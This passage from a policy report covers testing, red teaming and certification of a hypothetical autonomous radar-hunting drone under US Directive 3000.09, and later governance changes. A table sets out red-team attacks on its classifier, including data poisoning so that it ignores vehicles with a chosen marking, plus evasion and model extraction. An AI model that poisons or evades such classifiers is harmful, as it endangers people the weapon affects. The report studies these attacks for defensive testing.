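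A programme uses modelling and simulation throughout the cycle, from the first concept to operator training, so that it can try out a change before building it. Red teaming also takes place at every stage. An early red team may have only a paper design and a crude simulation to attack, but it can still persuade the programme to drop a bad concept. Later teams attack more detailed models and eventually the real machine.

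On the example aircraft, operators might report that the classifier performs badly in blowing dust. Engineers would retrain it and simulate thousands of dusty scenes, while a red team looked for ways to exploit the new version. Planners would tell operators not to rely on the classifier in dust until the update arrived. In a strictly linear programme, engineers might not act on the report until the next major upgrade.

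The cycle depends on some very early decisions, above all how to divide the system into functional modules and which tasks to assign to people. The Board wanted the division to allow a slow-changing core with faster-changing functions around it, and it wanted people's roles to be able to change too. For the example aircraft, this would mean keeping target selection and flight control separate from the start, because the second version will move target selection from the operator to the software.

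The Board accepted that this flexibility may increase a programme's initial cost and delay its start, in return for lower costs over the system's life. It warned that building a system for either extreme, full human control or complete autonomy, could be expensive. It also observed that tightly constrained designs tend to lead to more successful acquisitions but may produce less useful systems, and that fluid requirements raise costs. A programme should therefore stay flexible about the few functions it expects to change and fix the requirements for the rest.

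The Board's first recommendation asked the Pentagon's acquisition chief to require the following for all software-dominated systems, and autonomous ones in particular:

- Engineers follow best software practice and design for small upgrades that do not require retesting the full system.
- They develop subsystems iteratively.
- The programme decides early on functional modules, so that the system and people's roles can evolve.
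- It has a framework for assigning tasks across teams of people and machines.
- From the earliest stages, it plans and budgets for reliable datasets, use cases, simulation, verification, testing, user involvement and self-monitoring.
- Red teams work at all stages of development.

The second recommendation, to the same official, dealt with resilience to cyber-attack:

- Programmes follow department-wide rules of cyber hygiene throughout development.
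- They use best practice in requirements, design and supply chains to avoid introducing vulnerabilities.
- Systems have redundancy and monitor themselves against a baseline, so that they can alert the operator to spoofing or intrusion.
- Cyber-attack forms part of the overall red-team effort.
- The department works with the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command to collect and spread expertise in cyber red teaming.

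The Board did not mention anti-tamper or an audit trail in either recommendation, so a programme could follow both and still produce the aircraft that erases its own log. The Board did discuss erasing programs and recording decisions elsewhere in its report.

The budget item may be the hardest to carry out. Money for datasets and self-monitoring is tempting to cut because the benefits arrive years later, often under a different manager. The Board found that some programmes built models to explore a design, then failed to update them as the design changed. An outdated simulation can be worse than none, since it still produces results that look reliable. The 2025 strategy may help, because it proposes to keep program leaders in their jobs longer and to use modular open systems in every acquisition strategy as far as practicable, but its emphasis on speed could have the opposite effect.

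A continuous cycle also has no natural point at which someone must decide whether the programme should continue. Each update may be small, but together they can turn the aircraft into something nobody approved. Fixed reviews are slower, but they give an official outside the programme a chance to stop it.

### The two senior reviews

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 provides for two such reviews for most autonomous weapon systems. The first comes before formal development, which begins at Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. The second comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments. The Department of Defense counts a prototype as fielded if forces use it operationally, so a programme cannot avoid the review by calling its aircraft experimental.

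| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; the Vice Chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows people to exercise it over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
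| Limits on engagements | The design keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risks to people and things that are not targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
| Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity | The design addresses them and minimises failures | The programme has implemented them, and a monitoring regime is in place |
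| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training and tactics are adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI ethical principles | Plans are in place to follow them | The deployment and use of AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

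The monitoring regime has to identify changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. For the example aircraft, it might track how many images do not resemble the training data, or whether operators have started using the aircraft in towns.

Both lists cover auditability only indirectly, through the AI principles. Good training records might satisfy the "traceable" principle even if nobody could reconstruct an engagement. The principles also apply only to systems that incorporate AI, so they might not cover a radar-hunting weapon built entirely on fixed rules. The directive's general design clause still requires auditable technology, but the checklist doesn't prompt officials to ask for an onboard log.

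The change of reviewers creates another gap. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who sets anti-tamper policy and approves the program protection plan for the largest programmes, has no vote at the fielding review. The Under Secretary's office still has a member on the working group that supports the reviewers, so the reviewers can ask for its advice.

#### Which version needs review

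The current version of the example aircraft is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Its programme must still document why it is exempt, once before development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition route it follows.

The planned second version needs both reviews. Under the directive, an operator who switches on the mode has not "selected" enemy radars, because a specific target group must be a discrete group, such as one formation of tanks, and not a general class or a particular model of target.

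Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- Operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with personnel, or platforms with people aboard, against sudden or saturation attacks. They may select only materiel, such as incoming missiles.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against materiel.
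- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as jammers.

The second exemption would not cover the aircraft, even if the programme argued that attacking radars is self-defence. It requires supervision, meaning that an operator can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, and nobody can do that during a link outage. Hunting for radars also goes beyond self-defence. A variant that jammed radars and carried no missiles could qualify for the third exemption, even if it chose every target itself.

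In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The text sets no time limit on a waiver. Because a waiver covers only the review requirements, designers would still have to provide safety, anti-tamper protection, cybersecurity and auditable technology, but they would be under less pressure to prove they had done so without a senior review.

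A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the original approval. Adding missile launchers to the second version's target list would probably require new reviews. A routine retraining on the same radars probably would not, but 12 such updates together might. The programme should therefore compare each new version with the approved version as well as the previous one.

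These rules may soon change. In June 2026 the White House gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse the categories. Changes to the definitions could matter more than changes to the checklists. For example, if a "specific target group" came to include all radars of one model, the second version might no longer need review.

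### Reusing evidence through modular design

A programme with monthly updates cannot afford to prove everything again each time. Modular design helps if engineers record the assumptions under which the evidence for each module holds. The classifier's test results might assume images of a certain size, sharpness and brightness, arriving within a tenth of a second. When someone changes another module, engineers can then work through a short procedure:

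1. Test the changed module on its own.
2. Check whether its outputs still meet the assumptions of every module that uses them.
3. Retest the connections it touches, and any module whose assumptions no longer hold.
4. Keep the existing evidence for the rest, and run a short test of the whole aircraft in case the list of assumptions was incomplete.

Suppose the aircraft has six modules. Up to 15 pairs of modules might interact, but a change to one module directly affects at most five of those pairs. If testing a camera patch takes eight days, testing its connections takes seven and testing the whole aircraft takes three, the programme needs 18 days instead of the 90 assumed earlier for a full test, and could meet a 21-day patching deadline.

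The saving disappears if the assumptions were wrong or nobody wrote them down. For example, a camera patch that slightly increases contrast may pass every camera test. But if the classifier was trained on lower-contrast images, its earlier test results no longer apply, even though the classifier itself has not changed. Learned components are especially prone to this problem because engineers may not know which image features affect their output.

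The HACMS helicopter is a strong example of reusable evidence. Its seL4 kernel came with a mathematical proof, and the programme also used the kernel on a quadcopter. Engineers only had to show that each aircraft's configuration met the proof's conditions, not prove the kernel's code again, though few parts of an autonomous system have conditions this clear.

According to the Defense Science Board, the second processor that records decisions on the US Navy's Aegis combat system also runs a new function alongside the main system, so that operators can see its effects before engineers install it there. The example aircraft could gather evidence on next month's classifier by running it alongside the current one. With about 1,670 missions a month and 500 flagged vehicles on each, the fleet would produce some 830,000 comparisons. If the two versions disagreed on one in 100, analysts would have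 about 8,300 images to examine, and could start with those that one version classified as a military truck and the other as an ambulance.

This comparison would be good evidence of how the new version handles the images the current version collects. It would be weaker evidence of how the new version performs once it is in control, because the aircraft might then follow different vehicles and encounter different scenes. The comparison would also miss any mistake that both versions make. The Board gives no figures for how much testing the Aegis arrangement saved.

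### Testable requirements for the example aircraft

A phrase such as "appropriate anti-tamper" gives a contractor little guidance for the design and a tester nothing to measure. The requirements below are invented, but each sets a measurable pass/fail standard.

| Discipline | Requirement and measure | Evidence | Owner | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | The aircraft stays in its approved area with position errors of up to 900 metres: no crossings in 10,000 simulated runs and 50 flights | Simulation and flight records | Safety lead | Before the first armed flight |
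| System safety | The current version never releases a weapon more than 20 seconds after losing its link: no late releases in 3,000 trials | Tests on a ground rig | Safety lead | Before the first armed flight |
| Information assurance | The aircraft rejects all 1,000 altered, unsigned or outdated updates in a test set | Automated test report | Cybersecurity lead | Before Milestone C, then with every change to the update software |
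| Information assurance | With a red team in control of the camera computer, the aircraft can fly home but cannot fire, and is ready to fly again within 24 hours | Red-team report | Cybersecurity lead | Before Milestone C |
| Anti-tamper | With main power cut, the aircraft erases its classifier and mission keys within one second in at least 95 of 100 staged intrusions | Independent evaluation | Anti-tamper lead | Before Milestone C |
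| Anti-tamper | Tamper sensors give at most one false alarm in 100,000 missions | Heat, cold and vibration tests, then fleet records | Anti-tamper lead, with the safety lead | Before Milestone C, then in service |
| Audit trail | Outside investigators correctly reconstruct all of 20 staged engagements from the log | Their accounts, compared with the test range's own records | Lead systems engineer | Before fielding |
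| Audit trail | After each of ten staged captures, the owner can read the log and an evaluation team without the ground key cannot | Recovery trials | Lead systems engineer, with the anti-tamper lead | Before Milestone C |

The lead systems engineer owns the audit requirements in this table because US policy does not assign them to anyone else. The requirement in the last row needs two owners because either team could meet its half in a way that makes the other half fail.

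A measurable requirement can still be impossible to prove in time. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. Ten thousand simulated runs without a failure support a rate below three in 10,000, provided the simulation is realistic. To support the false-alarm requirement in the same way, the aircraft would have to fly 300,000 missions without a false alarm, which would take the whole fleet 15 years. Laboratory tests can take less time by exposing the sensors to harsher conditions, but they depend on assumptions about what causes false alarms. The official who approves production would have to accept the requirement as partly unproven, and the programme would have to keep counting false alarms once the aircraft was in service.

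## Testing, red teaming and monitoring after fielding

The rule that n clean trials support a failure rate below 3/n comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in 1,000, testers need so many trials that a system with exactly that failure rate would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time:

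0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If the system fails once during testing, the total rises to about 4,740 flights. A team that flies the example aircraft 600 times a year would need five years to complete 2,995 flights without a failure, and engineers would have updated the software 60 times by then. Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes even more trials. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, note that systems containing explosives typically need a risk of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million. Demonstrating a risk below one in a million through trials alone would take three million of them, so programmes rely on analysis instead.

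The calculation also assumes that testers draw the trials at random from the conditions of use. Sparrow and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to know how often an autonomous system will meet each condition, even without an adversary. An adversary makes this problem much worse. Suppose one kind of netting makes the example aircraft's classifier fail half the time, but only one vehicle in 10,000 carries it. The netting then causes an average of one failure in 20,000 trials, and a campaign of 2,995 trials has an 86 per cent chance of including no such failure. If the enemy discovers the effect and puts the netting on every vehicle, the classifier will fail half the time, and the test result, though correct for the earlier conditions, will no longer apply.

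### Simulation and its validation

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces. Just 20 factors with four settings each give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations.

Testers can reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of settings instead of every combination. Twenty factors with four settings each have only 3,040 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. This catches a classifier that fails in dust at low sun. It can miss one that fails only in dust, at low sun, over a paved road, and it does not cover factors that nobody listed.

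Simulation makes far larger numbers of tests affordable, and it covers events too rare or dangerous to stage. But the results are only as good as the simulator, so testers have to validate it against reality. For the example aircraft, they might do it like this:

1. Choose 100 real flights that cover different weather and terrain.
2. Recreate each flight in the simulator and predict what the classifier will do, without looking at what it did.
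3. Compare the mistakes one by one. If the real and simulated error rates are both 2 per cent but the errors fall on different vehicles, the match is a coincidence.
4. Use the simulator freely in the conditions it has matched, and treat its results elsewhere as leads to check.

Testers most want a simulator for conditions in which they have no real flights to check it against. Simulated failures are therefore more informative than simulated successes. Engineers can try to reproduce a simulated failure in the air, but 10,000 runs without a failure may only mean that the simulated dust is smoother than real dust.

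### Testing at the edges

Random trials mostly test easy, mid-range operating conditions. Sparrow and colleagues saw efficient searches for problem areas as one key to testing autonomous systems, though perhaps not sufficient. When a single factor varies, such as visibility, testers can repeatedly halve the range between a setting where the system works and one where it fails. Seven trials locate the boundary to within 1 per cent of the original range. When many factors vary, software can change the conditions step by step in whichever direction makes performance worse.

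Halving works only if performance declines steadily. A learned classifier may do well at two kilometres and at four but badly at three, so edge testing needs some random trials in between.

The boundary is useful to operators as well as engineers because it gives them a limit to observe in flight. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. On the example aircraft, testers could increase the dust during an exercise and measure how long the operator takes to stop relying on the labels.

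### Red teaming

A red team looks for the worst conditions, as an enemy would. Before the exercise starts, the programme and the team agree what the team may attack, how long it has, what it knows in advance and who can stop the exercise. They also need a concrete goal, such as "make the aircraft fire at a vehicle that the operator did not select". A team told only to "find vulnerabilities" can fill a report with minor faults.

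A red team's results depend heavily on the access it is given. A team that starts with only a radio shows what an outsider might do in a few weeks, while one with the code and documents, like the team that attacked the HACMS helicopter, is closer to an enemy who has had years to study the system or has captured an aircraft.

The 2024 manual requires four kinds of attack on AI as part of live-fire testing, which examines whether a system survives enemy action and how well it destroys its targets.

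| Attack | A red-team exercise on the example aircraft | The team succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Slip altered images into a copy of the training set | The classifier passes its usual tests but ignores vehicles with a chosen marking |
| Interrogation | Put thousands of images through a "captured" classifier | The team learns which vehicles it confuses |
| Evasion | Try paint, netting and decoys on a test range | The aircraft misses a real vehicle or flags a false one |
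| Extraction | Train an imitation from the classifier's outputs | The imitation makes the same mistakes as the original |

As the programme matures, red teams move from testing paper designs to testing the real machine. Before production, a red team should attack a whole aircraft operated by an ordinary crew, since tired operators are part of the system. After fielding, it should attack again when an update changes something an enemy can reach, and test whether earlier fixes still work.

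A red team's failure to find flaws is hard to interpret because its attacks are not a random sample of possible attacks. Using two teams that work separately gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16 different flaws, leaving about 4. The true number remaining is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

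### Recording how the machine decides

A test that measures only outcomes can show that a system failed, but not where. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decisions into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and argue that testers need instruments inside this process to tell which part went wrong.

They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, although they wrote before the investigation was finished. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Without the car's internal record, engineers might have blamed the sensors and bought better ones.

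On the example aircraft, the audit trail can do much of this recording. Test aircraft can also carry heavier recorders that capture intermediate results, though weight and power limit these too. Recording can slow the software, so testers should repeat some flights with the extra recorders switched off.

### Joining the evidence

The 2025 guidebook concludes that no single method provides enough evidence. It recommends combining analysis, simulation, mathematical proof and live tests in one assurance argument, which grows from single components to the complete system. In a much simplified argument about the second version of the aircraft, each part of the evidence might cover a different share of its engagements:

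| Conditions | Share of engagements | Evidence | Assumed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | Test flights | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unusual | 9% | Validated simulation | 1 in 100 |
| Outside the tested limits | 1% | A monitor stops nine in ten; the rest fail | 1 in 10 |

The overall rate is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.001 = 0.0028, or about one in 360. Over a third of that comes from the rarest 1 per cent of engagements, so a better monitor would help more than another thousand ordinary flights. If an enemy's deception pushes half of all engagements outside the tested limits, the rate calculated from the table rises to about one in 20, even though the aircraft is unchanged.

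An argument like this can look more certain than its inputs are. The guidebook does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

### Test data that developers never see

The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025, but the 2024 manual on operational testing has firmer rules. Under its most useful rule, developers train a model on one set of images, tune it on a second and share a third with testers. Testers keep a fourth, independent set that developers never see, and it must include unfamiliar examples as well as ordinary ones.

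If developers can see the test images, they will tend to improve the classifier on those images, even without meaning to. Monthly updates cause the same problem more slowly. After a year, developers will have learned a good deal about the test set from 12 rounds of results, without ever opening it. The manual says the independent set should grow over time, which helps if testers also retire old images.

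The test set needs many examples of the cases that matter. To be reasonably sure of noticing that ambulance recognition has dropped from 98 to 95 per cent, testers need several hundred ambulance images for each of desert, town and snow.

The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not mature. It would therefore not cover a language model that planned the aircraft's missions or a controller that had learned to fly in simulation.

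### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The testing section of the Department of Defense's 2023 text applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whatever its acquisition route. Changes made after the first round of operational testing need enough regression testing to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Programmes must use automated tools whenever feasible, and the tests must identify any new "operating states".

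The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. Taken literally, that could include every possible speed and position, so a programme has to choose a sensible level of detail. It then draws up a state transition matrix, which sets out how the system can move from one state to another. A simple one for the current version of the example aircraft could look like this:

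| From | To searching | To tracking | To ready to fire | To returning home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Only after an operator selects the vehicle | Yes |
| Ready to fire | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Returning home | Only on an operator's command | No | No | – |

Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require repeating operational testing of the whole system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees realistic testing by the services, decides what testing is needed in both cases.

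The second version of the aircraft adds no states to this table but changes one cell, because the aircraft could become ready to fire without an operator's selection. That change alone could justify a full retest. Retraining the classifier leaves the table unchanged, but may alter which vehicles the aircraft tracks. The state rules are therefore a poor guide to retraining, the most common risky update, and the programme has to rely on the general duty to test changes.

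The directive also requires tests showing that engineers can rapidly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms on new data. For weapons that need senior review, the programme must demonstrate before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. The directive doesn't specify how many days this may take, so a programme should set a limit and hold a drill. Suppose testers secretly plant a fault that makes the classifier label ambulances as trucks, and the team needs ten days to find it, retrain, test and update all 200 aircraft. The fleet flies about 550 missions in that time, so the force would need an interim measure, such as restoring the previous version or keeping the aircraft away from towns.

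### The load from monthly updates

The programme cannot repeat the full trial count for each update, because that would take 2,995 flights and the entire fleet flies only about 1,670 missions a month. Instead, it has to match the testing to what each update changes.

| Type of update | Number a year | Days of testing each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one ordinary module | 8 | 18 | 144 |
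| Retrains the classifier | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Changes how the aircraft moves between states | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| All updates | 12 | | 324 |

The 18 days for a modular test and the 90 days for a full one are the earlier assumptions, and the 30 days are a guess. One team could just about manage 324 days of testing a year if nothing went wrong. If one update in four fails and needs a second round, the total rises to 405 days, more than a year. The programme would then need a second team, or it could combine several changes into one release and accept slower security fixes.

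Releasing an update to a few aircraft first gives little evidence that the update is reliable. Ten aircraft fly about 19 missions in a week. If all 19 go well, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent. The trial is still worthwhile because it is enough to catch a gross fault before it reaches the whole fleet, and aircraft with the same design and training tend to fail in the same way, as Sparrow and colleagues point out.

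### Monitoring in service

A system's operating conditions change even without an update. Under the 2024 manual, test organisations are to help detect "data drift", meaning that the inputs no longer resemble those in the tests. They are also to support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

Fleet-wide averages can hide drift in a system's performance. Suppose operators normally reject one flagged vehicle in 100 as a mistake, but three in 100 over snow. If 5 per cent of missions are over snow, the fleet's rejection rate rises only from 1 to 1.1 per cent, which looks like noise. An analyst who separates the missions by terrain would see the higher rate over snow.

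Missed vehicles are harder to monitor than false alarms. When the classifier overlooks a truck under new netting, the operator has no flag to reject, so every measure looks normal or even slightly better. The programme can find such errors only if people regularly examine a random sample of images in which the classifier found no vehicles.

### Continuous certification

Continuous certification tries to renew the evidence with each patch, so that a system never depends on an approval of software it no longer runs. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from fortiss, describe an incremental form in which a change to one module reopens only the safety arguments that depend on it. For the example aircraft, it might work like this:

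1. Engineers link every claim in the assurance case to its evidence, and every piece of evidence to the software versions it covers.
2. When someone changes a module, a tool marks all the claims that depend on it as unproven.
3. Automated tests run again and attach their new results.
4. People judge the claims that tests cannot settle, and a named official accepts the remaining risk.
5. The update server releases the version only when no claim is still marked.

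If an assurance case has 400 claims and a camera patch affects 30, automated tests might renew 24 and leave six for people to review. This would save a lot of work, but if the step that identifies affected claims misses a dependency, such as the classifier's reliance on the camera's contrast, outdated evidence would stay in place.

Parts of continuous certification exist already. Automated build and test pipelines are ordinary practice in commercial software, and the Pentagon's security approvals are moving towards continuous assessment. Continuous safety certification of learned components for combat is still mostly a plan. Sofia and colleagues argue that existing safety certification assumes software that behaves predictably. They propose to demonstrate incremental certification for defence between 2027 and 2029 and to validate the full process under realistic operating conditions in 2029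 and 2030. Their institute has an interest in the work because it hopes to help build the demonstrators, but even its own dates suggest that the method is unfinished. In 2026 a programme could reasonably use continuous certification for ordinary software and for collecting evidence, while having people decide separately whether to approve each retrained classifier.

### Failures in recent trials

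In August 2025 Reuters reported that two drone boats from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had collided in a US Navy test off California. One boat had stalled, and the other ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person familiar with the events blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and third-party autonomy software.

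That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed in a Navy exercise in May, and that sailors had warned of possible loss of life. Anduril said such problems were a normal part of development.

That reply is partly fair, since tests exist to find faults. Press reports also tend to cover failures and omit the number of successful runs, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The reports do suggest that combining one company's vehicle with another's software requires its own tests, and that stopping in the path of another boat is unsafe. How much such failures matter in the long run depends on whether the people who decide on fielding hear about them.

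### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give lawmakers an independent view of whether weapons work. On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered deep cuts to the office. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the secretary expected to save $300 million a year. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

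GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the best account of what followed. Posts covering air warfare fell from 14 to four, then rose to six by January 2026, when the office had 45 civilian posts in total. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some of that drop came from programmes ending or merging rather than from the cuts. In its summary, GAO also credits the changes with streamlining some processes.

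Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in their knowledge. That gap would matter for a radar-hunting version of the example aircraft. The staff also warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These are the views of people whose office had just lost most of its posts, and they describe a risk rather than a particular weapon that failed, although an undocumented fault would be hard to identify.

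In a letter to the secretary, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross give further details from GAO's briefing (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The test office lost access to its central store of test data for about two months when its contractor support ended. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's rapid acquisition route, and GAO reported concerns that the services might be using that route to avoid operational testing. The letter argues for reversing the cuts, so it leaves out the partial recovery in staff.

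The directive's testing duties still apply to programmes that the office does not oversee. But the office is also supposed to decide when a changed weapon needs retesting, and it can hardly do that for a programme it isn't following. If the office did not oversee the example aircraft, the aircraft's own service would in practice decide how much testing each monthly update needed.

Outsiders can also see less of the results now. According to the letter, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. The watchdog group POGO has put copies of the old reports online.

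## Who sets the requirements across programmes in the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO

If each service decides how much to test its own aircraft, an authority above the services has to hold them all to a common standard. Otherwise an adversary will copy a shared classifier from the drone with the weakest protection, and investigators will struggle to reconstruct an engagement in which only one of two aircraft kept a log. Several authorities can set such a standard, but some authorities' standards are far more binding than others.

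| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence statute | Congress and the president | The Department of Defense | Congress, or an official whom the statute lets waive it |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Federal departments | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon leaders | The department and the armed services | Pentagon leaders |
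| JSP 936 | The UK Ministry of Defence | Its staff and forces, and suppliers through contracts | The ministry |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | The allies together | The allies, as a political commitment | In practice, each ally |
| UN guiding principles | States in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Nobody, legally | – |

The Pentagon issues most US rules on the four disciplines, including Standard 882E, the anti-tamper directive and the cybersecurity instructions, so its leaders can tighten, loosen or replace them without a vote in Congress. Congress has mostly required notification. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal year 2026 went further. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models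 the Pentagon uses, and a committee of senior officials to form policy on advanced AI.

### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy meant to make the armed forces "AI-first", a phrase quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The strategy counts security authorisations, testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the barriers to rapid fielding. It creates a board to remove such barriers, with power to waive non-statutory requirements. It also treats moving too slowly as riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned AI.

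In principle, such a board could waive many of the rules described so far. Waiving a duplicate security review for an office tool may do little harm, but waivers for the example aircraft are more worrying. The temptation to waive rules will also be stronger in some of the four disciplines than in others, because some omissions are harder to notice. Range staff and operators will notice if a programme skips its flight tests, but probably nobody will notice that it skipped the trial reconstruction of an engagement until a real engagement has to be reconstructed.

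### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 the president signed NSPM-11, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No revised text was public by early December, so the 2023 clauses on safety, anti-tamper, cybersecurity and auditable technology remain the latest published version. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, but outsiders cannot tell whether or how it changed those clauses.

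The new directive has to be consistent with the memorandum's four aims of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, which gives some indication of what it will contain. Under assurance, the White House requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with testing that supports its confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The example aircraft's contractor could therefore not send a retrained classifier to the fleet on its own authority. The government would need to hold a signing key, or one of two, and would have good reason to record every version it approved.

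The accountability section makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations on censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not discuss who would answer for an unintended engagement, or what evidence that person would need. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting, analysing and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but the published orders never use the term. Analysing an incident requires records, so an order on incident response could naturally have required an audit trail.

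Two other orders could affect programmes sooner than the directive. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI, and to develop a joint strategy with baseline security practices. Testers can apply a standard method directly, without first having to interpret a phrase such as "appropriate" cybersecurity.

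The president also ordered annual reviews of the directive. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, which is a fair argument for revising it often. But if the example aircraft takes five years to develop, its engineers could work under five versions of the rules, so each revision would need to state which programmes it covers and whether earlier approvals still hold.

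### The portfolio manager for unmanned systems

Hegseth gave one official much more direct control over requirements on 29 June 2026, when he signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The department posted the memorandum on 1 July. The manager reports to the Deputy Secretary and has these powers within the portfolio:

- Set and enforce joint technical standards, including modular open architectures.
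- Review, revise and establish safety certification standards.
- Act as milestone decision authority, unless the secretary or deputy assigns a programme to someone else.
- Oversee operational tests, decide when a system is ready for mass production, and halt fielding as far as the law allows.

The manager can also direct changes to the services' budget submissions for these systems. This may be the manager's strongest power, because an unfunded standard is easy to postpone.

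The portfolio covers smaller uncrewed aircraft, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems and autonomy software, but excludes existing major acquisition programmes. The upper limit for aircraft is the top of a Pentagon size class, about 600 kilograms. If the example aircraft weighs 500 kilograms and is not a major programme, the manager controls it. If it weighs 700 kilograms, the airframe falls outside the portfolio, but the classifier could still be covered as autonomy software. Two authorities might then disagree about who approves a monthly update. The manager must coordinate with excluded programmes on data, communications and interfaces, but the memorandum does not list safety.

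A single manager could still be a big improvement. One design for signed updates and one log format would cost less than dozens of separate ones, and the requirement for open architectures makes them easier to share. But the memorandum tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount", and it is a concern that the same official is responsible for delivering systems quickly, writing the safety standards and overseeing the tests.

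The advisory board is unlikely to correct this by itself. Three of the four officials who take part in Directive 3000.09's senior reviews are on it. The fourth, the Under Secretary for Policy, is not among the named members, although the manager must coordinate changes to autonomy policy with that office. The Deputy Secretary, who chairs the board and can waive the senior reviews, will hear every month how the portfolio is progressing and could then be asked to waive a review that is delaying it.

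### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

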